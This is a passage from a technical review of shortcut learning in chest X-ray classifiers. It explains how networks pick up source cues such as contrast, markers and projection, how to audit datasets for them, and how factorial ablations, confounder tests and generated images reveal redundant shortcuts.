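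Later work supports the general picture but shows that the preference for simple features depends partly on the network's design. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer ReLU network, a simple linear shortcut competes with a more complex true signal and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, which resembles complete confounding. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaced the ReLUs with learned activation functions and could steer networks towards either the digit or the photograph in collages of the two.

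### Pretrained and medical models

Many developers now start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Pretraining may make signs of disease easier to extract, but it also makes shortcuts easier to extract. Kina and Petersen argue that modern pretrained encoders don't solve the problem, because a classifier built on one can still use any identifiable cue that correlates with the label. Hermann and colleagues found that availability also affects which features networks pretrained on ImageNet rely on.

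*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from chest X-rays. The researchers found a component of a pretrained network that read annotations in the corners of 61.5% of the images. After they retrained all 12 layers on the medical task, the share was 62.5%, and 121 of the 123 images originally affected were still affected. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may reinforce the behaviour, but the percentages imply a test set of 200 images, so the increase is only two images. The persistence is much stronger evidence than the increase. It shows that fine-tuning left the shortcut intact, but not how much the diagnosis depended on it.

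Cues may also differ in how early a network can detect them. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in medical images, including CheXpert radiographs. The network detected noise spread across the whole image in its early layers and small shapes in later ones. If real shortcuts behave the same way, deleting markers would still leave differences in noise and contrast that are at least as easy for the network to learn.

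*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) compared the layers of networks trained on clean and skewed versions of ordinary photographs. Shallow layers mainly encoded the shortcuts, and deeper layers mainly lost the features that would have worked on clean data. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can suppress an unused cue.

Simplicity bias can also favour easy cues that aren't shortcuts. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) studied infrared images in which the easy spectral cues were related to the true classes. These cues alone gave an average accuracy of 82.6% in training and 76.0% on test images. The networks were slow to learn more complex patterns, which would have helped with only a small share of the images, and test performance levelled off. Even with no shortcut left, a network may therefore learn only the most obvious sign of a disease.

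### When the network should learn the disease

The first worked example gives one condition for avoiding a switch: the remaining shortcuts must be weaker than the disease signal. If heart size were correct 70% of the time instead of 90%, its weight would be 0.85, and the lesion's 1.10 would decide. But two such shortcuts with independent errors have a combined weight of 1.69, enough to overrule the lesion whenever they agree. The shortcuts therefore have to be weaker jointly, not just one by one. (Cues that share a cause, such as projection, add less than this because they tend to be wrong together.)

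A completely confounded data set can hardly meet this condition, because signs of disease rarely predict the label as reliably as the source does.

A shortcut can also be too difficult to be a threat. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured difficulty as the number of layers a network needs before its classification of an image stops changing. They then stacked two small pictures, both of which predicted the label perfectly, and trained a ResNet-18. To see what it had learned, they blanked out the picture that served as the shortcut:

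| Shortcut picture | Intended picture | Which is harder to learn? | Accuracy on the intended picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car | Coat or dress | Shortcut | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digit | Coat or dress | Intended picture | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car | Handwritten digit | Shortcut | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one class with a white patch | Handwritten digit | Intended picture | 68.8% |

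The last figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the others are clear. A perfectly predictive shortcut did almost no harm when the intended picture was easier to learn. Murali and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on the network, so the same shortcut may harm one design but not another.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that minimises

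$$L+N\cdot D,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the learned rule, $N$ is the number of training images, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. From this it follows that a complex rule based on the disease beats a simple shortcut when

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{disease}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{disease}}},$$

provided that the disease predicts the label better. If the disease rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per image, it wins above 50,000 images. If the shortcut predicts the label at least as well, no number of images is enough.

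More data can even do harm, because once there are enough images to justify a complicated rule, a network may learn to recognise the source from subtle details. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits switched cues in the order their theory predicted. By the same logic, a larger collection from the same confounded hospitals could lead a network to replace a crude shortcut with a subtler one.

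The other way to prevent a switch is to break the link between the remaining shortcuts and the label. If an enlarged heart is equally common in positive and negative training images, predictions from heart size are correct 50% of the time and its weight is $\ln 1=0$. If every hospital supplies the same proportion of positives, any cue that depends only on the hospital also has zero weight. Projection still predicts the label if each hospital X-rays its sicker patients in bed.

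A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the training images (0.85%) showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men.

Collecting images from many machines makes any one machine's traces less predictive, but the labels must be balanced across the machines, according to *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of a technique that forms images from sound produced by light. Even a single machine can supply a shortcut if researchers recruit patients and controls at different times, because its sensors age and its software changes in between.

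A network can also encode information about the source that isn't needed to predict the disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment with UNI, a pretrained model for microscope images of tissue. Suppressing information about the hospital in the model's features lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the disease prediction evidently didn't require the suppressed information, though it could still have drawn on shortcuts unrelated to the hospital.

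## How can one find which revealing features a data set contains?

Developers can audit a data set for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. They first train a network to predict each image's source. Then they measure individual cues and predict the source from those measurements. Finally, they train networks on images that keep only one kind of cue. The audit shows which shortcuts a diagnostic model could learn, but not which it will learn.

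### Step 1: Can a network name the source?

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a DenseNet-161 to recognise which of four large datasets a radiograph came from: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH-CXR14 or PadChest. The network reached an F1 score of 0.993. All the images were PA views, so a difference in projection is unlikely to explain the result.

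Differences in disease might partly explain why the collections can be told apart. Images labelled "no finding" made up 23% of the CheXpert subset and 75% of the PadChest subset. Someone who knew only whether an image had a finding could separate these two collections with an AUC of 0.76, even if both hospitals used identical machines. Across all four collections, someone who knew the disease label perfectly could identify the source about 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mix of diseases could therefore account for a moderate score but not a near-perfect one.

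Developers should therefore compare only images with the same diagnosis. "No finding" is usually the best choice because its labels are more reliable. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with 75–85% of the "no finding" labels but only 15–45% of the pneumonia labels. A network that separates two hospitals' "pneumonia" images may partly be detecting differences in their labelling errors.

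The images also need the same file format. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes converting every image to JPEG, although conversion can't undo earlier compression. Each patient's images should all go in either the training set or the test set. A simple check is to divide one hospital's patients at random into two pretend sources. A network trained to tell them apart should score about 0.5, and a clearly higher score suggests an error, such as the same patient appearing in both sets.

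If the network can identify the real sources, developers can repeat the test within one projection, one manufacturer or one age group. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the network was using the factor they held constant, provided that enough images remain for training. Developers should also list the share of positive images from each source, because a recognisable source helps a diagnostic model only if that source predicts the diagnosis.

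### When each diagnosis has its own source

Under complete confounding, no two sources share a diagnosis, so a network may tell the sources apart by recognising the disease. Sometimes the sources do have images with a shared diagnosis, but the developers left them out. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning* describes a training set with 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 5,000 healthy images from NIH-CXR14, although both archives contain both kinds. Developers who start with such a set can return to the archives and compare healthy images from one with healthy images from the other. *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* describes two tuberculosis collections that allow the same comparison. The one from Montgomery County in Maryland has 80 normal images and 58 with tuberculosis, and the one from Shenzhen in China has 326 normal and 336 abnormal images.

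If an archive contains only one class, the evidence is less direct. When the positives come from several archives, as in COVIDxB8, developers can train a network to tell those archives apart. If it succeeds, the archives are recognisable within one diagnosis, but this doesn't show how much the positive archives differ from the negative one. Developers can also train a network on only the corners and outermost edges of the images, where pneumonia doesn't appear. If this network separates the classes, it must be using something other than the pneumonia itself, though that could still be a consequence of illness, such as the patient's position in bed.

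Researchers can also apply a detector that others trained on different data, as described below. None of these methods can show how much of a difference inside the lungs is due to disease and how much is due to the source.

### Step 2: Measure the cues and combine them

Next, developers turn each suspected cue into a number. Besides the measurements described earlier (lung area, the cardiothoracic ratio, the overlap of the shoulder blades with the lungs, and sharpness), they can use intensity moments, which are the average, spread and asymmetry of the histogram, and texture statistics, such as how often two particular shades occur side by side. Sharpness, intensity and texture are best measured separately inside and outside the lungs. Developers then predict the source from each measurement alone, from each pair and from all of them together, again using images with the same diagnosis.

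The prediction model should be able to learn more than a single threshold. Suppose one hospital has two machines, one sharper and one blurrier than the only machine at another hospital. Ranking the images by sharpness could give an AUC of 0.5, but a rule with two thresholds would identify the hospital perfectly.

Published averages can show roughly how revealing a single measurement is. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same four collections as Rafferty and Rajan but included all frontal views. The left lung filled an average of 12.2% of the image in CheXpert and 16.8% in PadChest, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 4.4 points. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, left-lung area alone separates these two collections with an AUC of about 0.79. The average in MIMIC-CXR was 13.4%, and the same calculation gives an AUC of only 0.59 for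 separating it from CheXpert. Dack and Dai didn't match the images by diagnosis or projection, so some of the difference may come from sicker patients.

An invented example shows how to interpret a pair of cues. Suppose that lung area predicts the source with an AUC of 0.85, the cardiothoracic ratio with an AUC of 0.80, and both together with an AUC of 0.87. To judge whether the gain from 0.85 to 0.87 is small, we need to know what two unrelated cues would achieve. If both measurements are bell-shaped, have the same spread in each source and vary independently within each source, then

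$$\text{AUC}_{\text{both}}=\Phi\left(\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}\right),\qquad z_i=\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $z_1=1.04$ and $z_2=0.84$, so the expected AUC is 0.91. If the ratio added nothing at all, the AUC would stay at 0.85. The observed 0.87 is about a third of the way from 0.85 to 0.91, so much of what the ratio reveals about the source is already in the lung area.

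| Cues available | AUC for the source (invented) |
|---|---|
| Lung area and cardiothoracic ratio | 0.87 |
| Lung area alone | 0.85 |
| Cardiothoracic ratio alone | 0.80 |
| Both, if they varied independently | 0.91 |

The ratio adds 0.02 to the AUC, so a developer who judged it by that gain might ignore it. But if the developer equalised only the lung areas, the ratio would still give an AUC of 0.80. An audit should therefore report each cue's AUC on its own as well as how much it adds to the other cues.

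The comparison with the expected value matters because the AUC can't exceed 1. Two independent cues with AUCs of 0.98 each reach 0.998 together, a gain of less than 0.02, even though neither duplicates the other's information. Sampling error can also hide or imitate a small gain. With 300 images from each source, the standard error of an AUC of 0.85 is about 0.016, so developers should compare the models on the same test patients and resample those patients to estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

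To find out why two cues overlap, developers can hold a possible common cause constant, such as projection. If both AUCs fall to about 0.5 among posteroanterior (PA) images, projection probably explained both.

One can also compare the AUC from all the measurements with the network's AUC from step 1. If the measurements reach 0.90 and the network reaches 0.99, the network is probably using something that nobody measured.

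### Step 3: Show the network only one kind of cue

Dack and Dai looked for such unmeasured cues by removing most of the information from the images before training. They took 100,000 images from each collection and saved them all at the same size and with the same JPEG compression. Their best network, a ResNet-50, had to name the collection, with a score of about 25% expected from guessing:

| What the network saw | F1 score | What else the images can reveal |
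|---|---|---|
| Rectangle around the lungs, top corners covered | 99.3% | Nearly every cue inside the rectangle |
| Lungs, heart and adjoining vessels only | 99.0% | The outline and size of the organs |
| Either of these, cut into shuffled patches | 96.1–97.8% | Pieces of outline, and how many patches contain lung |
| Outlines of 14 structures | 88.6% | Errors by the segmentation program |
| Filled shapes of the same structures | 86.6% | The same errors, and disease that hides an organ's edge |
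| Either kind of image, with all pixels shuffled | 57.8–62.5% | The share of black background |

Shuffling the pixels destroys all shapes and textures but preserves the histogram. Dack and Dai had also given every image the same average brightness and contrast, so the network could use only the shape of the histogram. In the images of the lungs and heart, however, the number of black background pixels still reveals the size of the organs, as it does after lung masking. Developers can test intensity alone by taking the same number of pixels from inside each patient's lungs.

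Shuffled patches are meant to preserve texture without anatomy, but large patches can still show a rib, part of the heart's border or a letter. Small patches from well inside the lungs are less likely to include these. They still show any haze caused by disease, which is another reason to compare images with the same diagnosis.

Dack and Dai concluded that intensity and texture were the main sources of bias, which is well supported because the network did better with shuffled patches than with outlines. Their claim that anatomical structure was "largely irrelevant" is too strong, since outlines without any texture still gave a score of almost 89%. A developer who removed every difference in texture would still have a data set whose sources were easy to recognise. The network didn't need fine detail either, as it scored 93.7% on cropped images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

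In *POTHER*, Szczepański, Sitek and colleagues (2022) also used small patches to train a COVID-19 classifier, which they designed to avoid shortcuts. They resized each radiograph to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and trained the network on 80-by-80-pixel squares centred inside the lungs. To diagnose an image, the network classified many such squares and took a majority vote. Hospital markings never appeared in the squares, and saliency maps mostly highlighted lung tissue instead of cables or the edge of the lung.

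The published results don't show whether training POTHER on squares of lung stopped it from using an image's source as a shortcut. On 300 COVIDx images, POTHER had an accuracy of 90.3% and an F1 score of 0.974 for COVID-19, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on larger images had an accuracy of 90.6%. Szczepański and colleagues didn't test whether the squares revealed the source, or how the classifier performed on images from elsewhere. COVIDx images differ in contrast and sharpness, and a square of lung would preserve those differences, so the high F1 score could come from the disease, the source or both. The researchers acknowledge that a model may start to rely on another undesirable feature once developers have dealt with the known ones.

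### Certified shortcut detectives

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to test for one suspected cue at a time. To build a detector for contrast, they took 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, divided them at random into two equal groups and altered the contrast of one group. The groups didn't differ in disease or source, so a network could separate them only by the alteration. They built a detector for sharpness in the same way.

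Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan. The positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months, so the researchers expected them not to differ in contrast or sharpness. In the first test, the detector had to score about 0.5 on the unaltered images, which would show that it didn't mistake COVID-19 for a change in contrast or sharpness. In the second, the researchers altered either the positives or the negatives, and the detector had to separate the two classes almost perfectly. Detectors based on five network designs scored 0.47 to 0.56 on the unaltered images and separated the classes perfectly after the alteration. Zhang and colleagues called the detectors that passed "certified shortcut detectives".

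These detectives found the differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also used them to compare artificially generated radiographs with real ones from MIMIC-CXR. The contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05, which is as revealing as 0.95. Developers who add generated images to just one class could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues described the three collections that medical professionals assembled as free of these shortcuts, but a small difference may remain. The contrast detective's AUC for BIMCV was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57), and under their own rule, an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut. However, some detectives also scored 0.56 on the unaltered Henry Ford images, so an AUC this close to 0.5 could reflect either a weak shortcut or the method's own error.

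A clean result also doesn't rule out cues that the detectives weren't trained to recognise, such as lung size, the position of the shoulders or side markers. Zhang and colleagues point this out and suggest building further detectives. Even a difference in sharpness could be missed if some positive images were sharper than the negatives and others were blurrier, because the two effects could cancel out in the AUC.

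The main advantage of this method is that it works on completely confounded data, because the detector learns from other images. The test on Henry Ford's patients checks that the detector doesn't respond to COVID-19 itself, though that result might not hold if the disease in the new data set is much more severe.

### Measuring tools and their errors

Measuring lung area or heart size in thousands of images requires automatic segmentation. *CheXmask* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) provides 657,566 sets of lung and heart outlines for five large collections, including the four that Dack and Dai used. The outlines don't include the shoulder blades, so measuring scapular overlap requires another program or manual work.

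Two physicians corrected the program's outlines in 50 images from each collection. Gaggion and colleagues compared the originals with the corrections using the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. For the lungs, the average scores against the first physician's corrections ranged from 0.949 in CheXpert to 0.982 in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. For the heart, they ranged from 0.912 to 0.948. These scores may overstate the program's accuracy because the physicians edited its outlines instead of drawing their own.

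Unequal segmentation errors can create a false difference between sources. If every error were missed lung, the Dice scores of 0.949 for CheXpert and 0.982 for VinDr-CXR would mean that the program had found 90.3% and 96.5% of the lung area, respectively. Lungs of equal size would then appear about 6% smaller in CheXpert. This is an extreme case, because missed and wrongly included areas usually cancel to some extent, but the Dice score doesn't show how much.

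Gaggion and colleagues also estimated the quality of every outline without a physician. Their program uses an image and its outline as a template to segment other images with known outlines, and a poor result suggests that the template was poor. In a test, these estimates correlated with the true Dice scores at 0.94. One of the worst outlines in PadChest belonged to a picture of a mobile phone. Gaggion and colleagues recommend discarding outlines with an estimate below 0.7, as Sourget and colleagues did for PadChest.

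The estimated quality was lower for AP than for PA images in every collection the researchers compared. Developers should therefore include the quality estimate among their cues. If it predicts the source, the segmentation errors probably differ between sources too. Developers can then check a sample by hand or test their program on *POLCOVID*, a Polish database with manually drawn lung outlines for its own images and four older collections. Gaggion and colleagues recommend separately comparing the cardiothoracic ratio with manual measurements.

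Text, intensity and projection need other tools. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free program developed and tested with images from 39 centres in seven countries. It standardises the grey levels, removes text, crops the borders, identifies the projection and flags poor-quality images for a radiologist to review. Standardising the grey levels reduced the differences in intensity between manufacturers.

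AutoQC removed all the text from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It left some or all of the text in 2.7%. In 0.47%, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs. These error rates are low, but they are averages, so the program can still often miss the markings from a particular hospital. AutoQC detected only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because it overlooked scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, it detected all the remaining poor-quality ones.

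Developers can't rely on the information stored with an image to identify its projection. Selby and colleagues found that the description field in the original hospital files named a projection in only 56.5% of cases. In 2.9% of those, it would have led a developer to label a side view as a frontal one.

They also trained networks to distinguish AP from PA images. A network trained on the original radiographs became significantly less accurate on test images with the text removed. Networks trained on images without text performed well whether or not the test images contained it. The rest of the image was therefore enough to identify the projection, even though the first network had relied partly on the text.

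## How can one test a trained model when one feature can stand in for another?

To test a trained model for redundant shortcuts, developers have to remove the suspected cues together as well as one at a time, because a model that depends almost entirely on two shortcuts may perform nearly as well when only one is removed.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of a balanced test set and that its developers suspect two cues, A and B. They neutralise each cue in the test images, first alone and then together, without retraining. These accuracies are invented:

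| | B present | B neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A neutralised | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Removing A costs 0.03 and removing B costs 0.01, so someone who tested the cues separately would put their total effect at 0.04. Removing both costs 0.44. The other 0.40 appears only in the joint test:

$$(0.99-0.55)-\big[(0.99-0.96)+(0.99-0.98)\big]=0.40.$$

Statisticians call this design a factorial experiment and the 0.40 an interaction. With this sign convention, the interaction is positive when the cues are redundant and negative when they are complementary. If the model needed both cues, removing either one alone would lower the accuracy to 0.55, and the two single drops would sum to 0.88, twice the joint drop.

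Accuracy alone can be misleading. Removing both cues might lower every image's score by the same amount. The model would then classify every patient as healthy, and its accuracy would fall to 0.50, even though it still ranked the patients in the same order. The AUC would not change, so developers should report both measures.

Testers should also record the log odds, which can reveal a cue even when removing it leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Suppose A adds 6 to an image's log odds, B adds 5 and the rest of the image contributes −3, for a total of 8. The total falls to 2 without A and to 3 without B, so the diagnosis stays positive in both cases. Only removing both cues, which gives −3, changes the diagnosis, but removing either one clearly lowers the score. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap had this kind of effect. The log odds don't help if the network has learned something closer to "A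 or B", because removing one cue then barely changes the score.

### More than two cues

With $k$ cues, each either present or neutralised, there are $2^k$ conditions, so three cues give 8, six give 64 and ten give 1,024. Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three cues is sufficient, accuracy stays high when any one or two are removed and collapses only when all three are gone.

Testing a model with fixed weights on 1,000 images under 64 conditions requires 64,000 predictions, which takes little compute. Most of the work is making and checking the edits. Retraining the network for every condition, with five random seeds each, would require 320 training runs.

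A shorter design for three or more cues tests the model with no cues removed, with each cue removed alone, with all but one removed (keeping each cue in turn), and with all removed. For $k$ cues, this takes $2k+2$ conditions, or 14 for six cues. The all-but-one conditions show whether a single cue can maintain accuracy by itself, but the design can miss a pair of cues that works only in combination. Developers can also group cues that share a cause. To test for projection, for example, they might first neutralise heart size, lung height and shoulder blade position together, and examine them separately only if the group matters.

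### Editing the images without spoiling them

The candidate features should come from an audit of the data set. Including one cue that doesn't predict the label also helps, since removing it should have little effect.

Neutralising a cue is usually better than deleting it, because a radiograph with its marker blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. Developers can instead give every image a marker drawn at random from the whole collection, so that markers remain but no longer help predict the label. They can likewise match each image's contrast, or the size of its lung fields, to that of a randomly chosen image. They then need to measure all the cues again, because changing one can alter another. Enlarging the lungs, for example, also blurs them.

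A model may favor one answer even when the image contains no medical information. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. A simple classifier with a separate output for each finding, built on a pretrained network for radiographs, reported the finding in 76.6% of the noise trials and 84.0% of the cat trials. Three models that also took a written question never answered "yes" for either kind of image. A model's accuracy on badly damaged images therefore depends partly on its default answer and on how many of the patients are ill.

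Random-patch controls measure how much damage the editing alone does. In the invented example, developers would edit two random patches of the same sizes as A and B. If this lowered the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.90, the editing might account for 0.09 of the joint drop and the cues for the remaining 0.35 or so. A control with only one patch would underestimate the editing damage, because damage can grow faster than the number of edits.

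The position of the control matters too. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as diseased and, as controls, equally large regions in a corner of the image or at an anatomically matched position. A corner would be a poor control in an audit of shortcuts because markers and text are often there. Cues that cover the whole image need a different kind of control, such as a contrast change of the same size that doesn't make the image resemble one from another source.

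Developers should repeat these tests on networks trained from different random seeds. When two cues are equally useful, chance may decide which one a network relies on. Suppose that one network loses 0.30 without cue A and nothing without cue B, and that another does the reverse. The average loss of 0.15 for each cue would suggest that both networks use both cues, but the separate results for each seed would show that each network relies on only one.

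### Why a saliency map can't show redundancy

A saliency map is useful when the influential pixels form a marker in the corner of the image, but much less useful when several cues occupy the same pixels. If the map highlights the edge of the heart, the network may be responding to the heart's size, its shape or the contrast at its border. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) make the same point about an organ's density and shape in *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining*.

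A map also doesn't show what the network would do without the highlighted cue. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. Either cue is enough for the rule $A+B-AB$, while $AB$ requires both, but the two rules give the same output when both cues are present and when neither is. Expected gradients, the method that DeGrave and colleagues used, moves both values from 0 to 1 together and averages the slope along the way. The slope with respect to $A$ is $1-B$ for the first rule and $B$ for the second, and the average is one half in both cases.

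| Rule | Output with both cues | Output with only one | Importance of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $A+B-AB$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half: $(A+B)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary: $AB$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The maps are identical, even though removing one cue leaves the output unchanged under the first rule and changes it completely under the last. A simpler method that uses only the slope at the original image does worse with the first rule, because $1-B$ is zero at that image and neither cue appears on the map.

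Saliency maps also have practical problems. The preprint of *RoentMod* cites studies in which the maps hardly changed after researchers randomised the network's weights, so a map may mostly trace the edges in an image. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, mapped a network trained to tell AP from PA views and found that the markers mattered, but so did pixels all over the image, including the lungs. A map that highlights only the lungs is therefore not evidence that a classifier ignores the view.

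### Testing for the confounder instead of its features

Janizek and colleagues avoided having to list every feature that reveals the view. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia on frontal CheXpert radiographs, then trained a small second network to predict the view from the pneumonia score alone. If the score is independent of the view, the second network can do no better than chance.

It did much better than chance for view, but not for the patient's sex, although networks given the images themselves could recognise both almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.0 and 0.9997. The difference came from the training labels. Pneumonia was nearly twice as common in PA images (3.9%) as in AP images (2.1%), the opposite of the usual pattern, but about equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%). The pneumonia classifier apparently used view because it helped predict the labels, whereas sex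 did not.

Even a perfect pneumonia detector's output would slightly predict the view, because the disease rates differ between views. But its AUC for the view would be only $0.5+(0.039-0.021)/2=0.509$, so the difference in rates can't explain a clearly visible dependence of the output on the view. Other illnesses could contribute if they look like pneumonia and are more common in one view. Repeating the test on images with no finding would largely rule out that explanation.

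This test has an advantage over ablation when cues are redundant. If the network can infer the view from the heart, the shoulders or a printed word, its score will depend on the view whichever one it uses. But the test can't show which feature is responsible, and it works only for recorded confounders.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how strongly a network represented a patient's age. They gave a network that detected pleural effusion in NIH radiographs a second output for age. By strengthening, weakening or reversing the training signal from this output, they could make the network represent age more or less clearly. They trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

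For each network, they measured two things: the error of a simple model that predicted age from its internal representation, and how much its true and false positive rates changed with age. If networks that represent age less clearly also treat ages more equally, the correlation between the two is negative, which Brown and colleagues take as the sign of a shortcut. They repeated the test on altered versions of the data and on a classifier of skin conditions:

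| Task and training data | Difference in mean age between classes | Correlation | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The three effusion results follow the expected order, which is good evidence that the test responds to age shortcuts. The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that age shortcuts probably don't explain the unequal performance there, but −0.177 isn't far from the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut, and only the second is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

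They also showed that representing an attribute is different from relying on it. Among networks that represented age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

Their test needs recorded attributes, examines them one at a time, and detects whether a shortcut is present but not how large it is. It could also miss a substitution. If developers weakened a network's representation of projection and the network began relying on scanner contrast instead, its error rates might become more equal between projections even though it relied on a shortcut as much as before. Brown and colleagues also found in simulations that an attribute's representation can vary a lot with the random seed, so developers have to check that their intervention changed the representation.

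### Generated images

Generated edits can change an image in ways that a simple patch cannot. In *RoentMod*, researchers added one of six findings to radiographs that had none and recorded how four existing models' scores for the other five changed. In every model, the added findings changed scores that they should not have affected. The effect was smallest in Ark+, a large pretrained model, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another pretrained model, the pneumonia and oedema scores rose by 58 to 75 points.

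Some of these reactions may have been correct. Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic, and the six requested findings appeared in 89–99% of cases. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35–50% of the images for most other findings. In those images, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct. An enlarged heart does not explain a higher score for hernia, though, so the overall conclusion probably holds.

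The generator may also leave changes that radiologists can't see. Running normal images through it and requesting a normal chest would show how much these changes affect the scores. Because the tool only adds diseases, it wouldn't reveal a dependence on contrast or positioning.

Han and colleagues instead used the model to find which image changes it associated with a disease. Their system, DiffChest, combines a classifier with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 515,704 chest radiographs. To explain a diagnosis, they shift the internal representation of a healthy radiograph until the classifier gives a high probability of disease, then generate an image from the new representation. If the disease is pneumonia, for example, and a catheter also appears in the image, the model has linked the two.

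The generated images showed drains, wires, catheters and signs of other diseases. Three radiologists then looked for the treatment-related items in 303 real radiographs and found at least one in 82.2% of those labelled with heart insufficiency, 42.2% of those with pleural effusion and 16.7% of those with pneumothorax. The radiologists agreed closely on most labels.

This confirms that the objects existed in the data, but not that they predicted the disease, since the reported percentages cover only images that carried each label. A catheter in 42% of the effusion images would be useless as a shortcut if 42% of the other images also had one. Some rows are also trivial. For example, 94.4% of images labelled "endotracheal tube" contained a treatment-related item, but the tube is itself such an item.

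A generated image may show several linked cues at once, so it is a good source of cues to test in a factorial experiment. It doesn't show how much each cue contributes, and a person looking at the image is unlikely to notice a slight change in noise.

The tests would give different results for a classifier that uses projection and can recognise it from either the size of the heart or the position of the shoulder blades:

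| Test | Would it detect the use of projection? | Would it show that either feature is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each feature separately | Probably not | No |
| Removing them separately and together | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting projection from the score | Yes | No |
| Varying how strongly the network represents projection | Yes, if error rates differ between projections | No |
| Adding a disease with an image generator | No | No |
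| Generating the image that the model associates with disease | Only if a reader notices the changes | No |

### Audits of newer models

Many recent systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Auditors of these systems first have to establish that the model uses the image. Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight systems up to 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then replaced each radiograph with another patient's and kept the question the same. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" every time. A factorial test of that model would show no effect of any cue, alone or jointly, so an auditor who hadn't checked whether it uses the image might wrongly conclude that it is free of shortcuts.

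Four systems used the image. They changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the image was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label for the finding, but also 18–26% when the new patient had the same label. The second figure serves as a control, much like a random patch, and subtracting it leaves an effect of 23 to 42 percentage points. The effect was 16 to 34 points on questions where all the images had the same view. Part of the apparent response to disease may therefore have been a response to the view, although the same-view questions were also a smaller and possibly different sample.

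*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes six image conditions, including a blank image, an image cut into shuffled patches, and an image with 30% of its area hidden at random. Shuffling removes many cues about positioning at once but keeps most cues about the scanner, so it can't separate the individual cues within either group.

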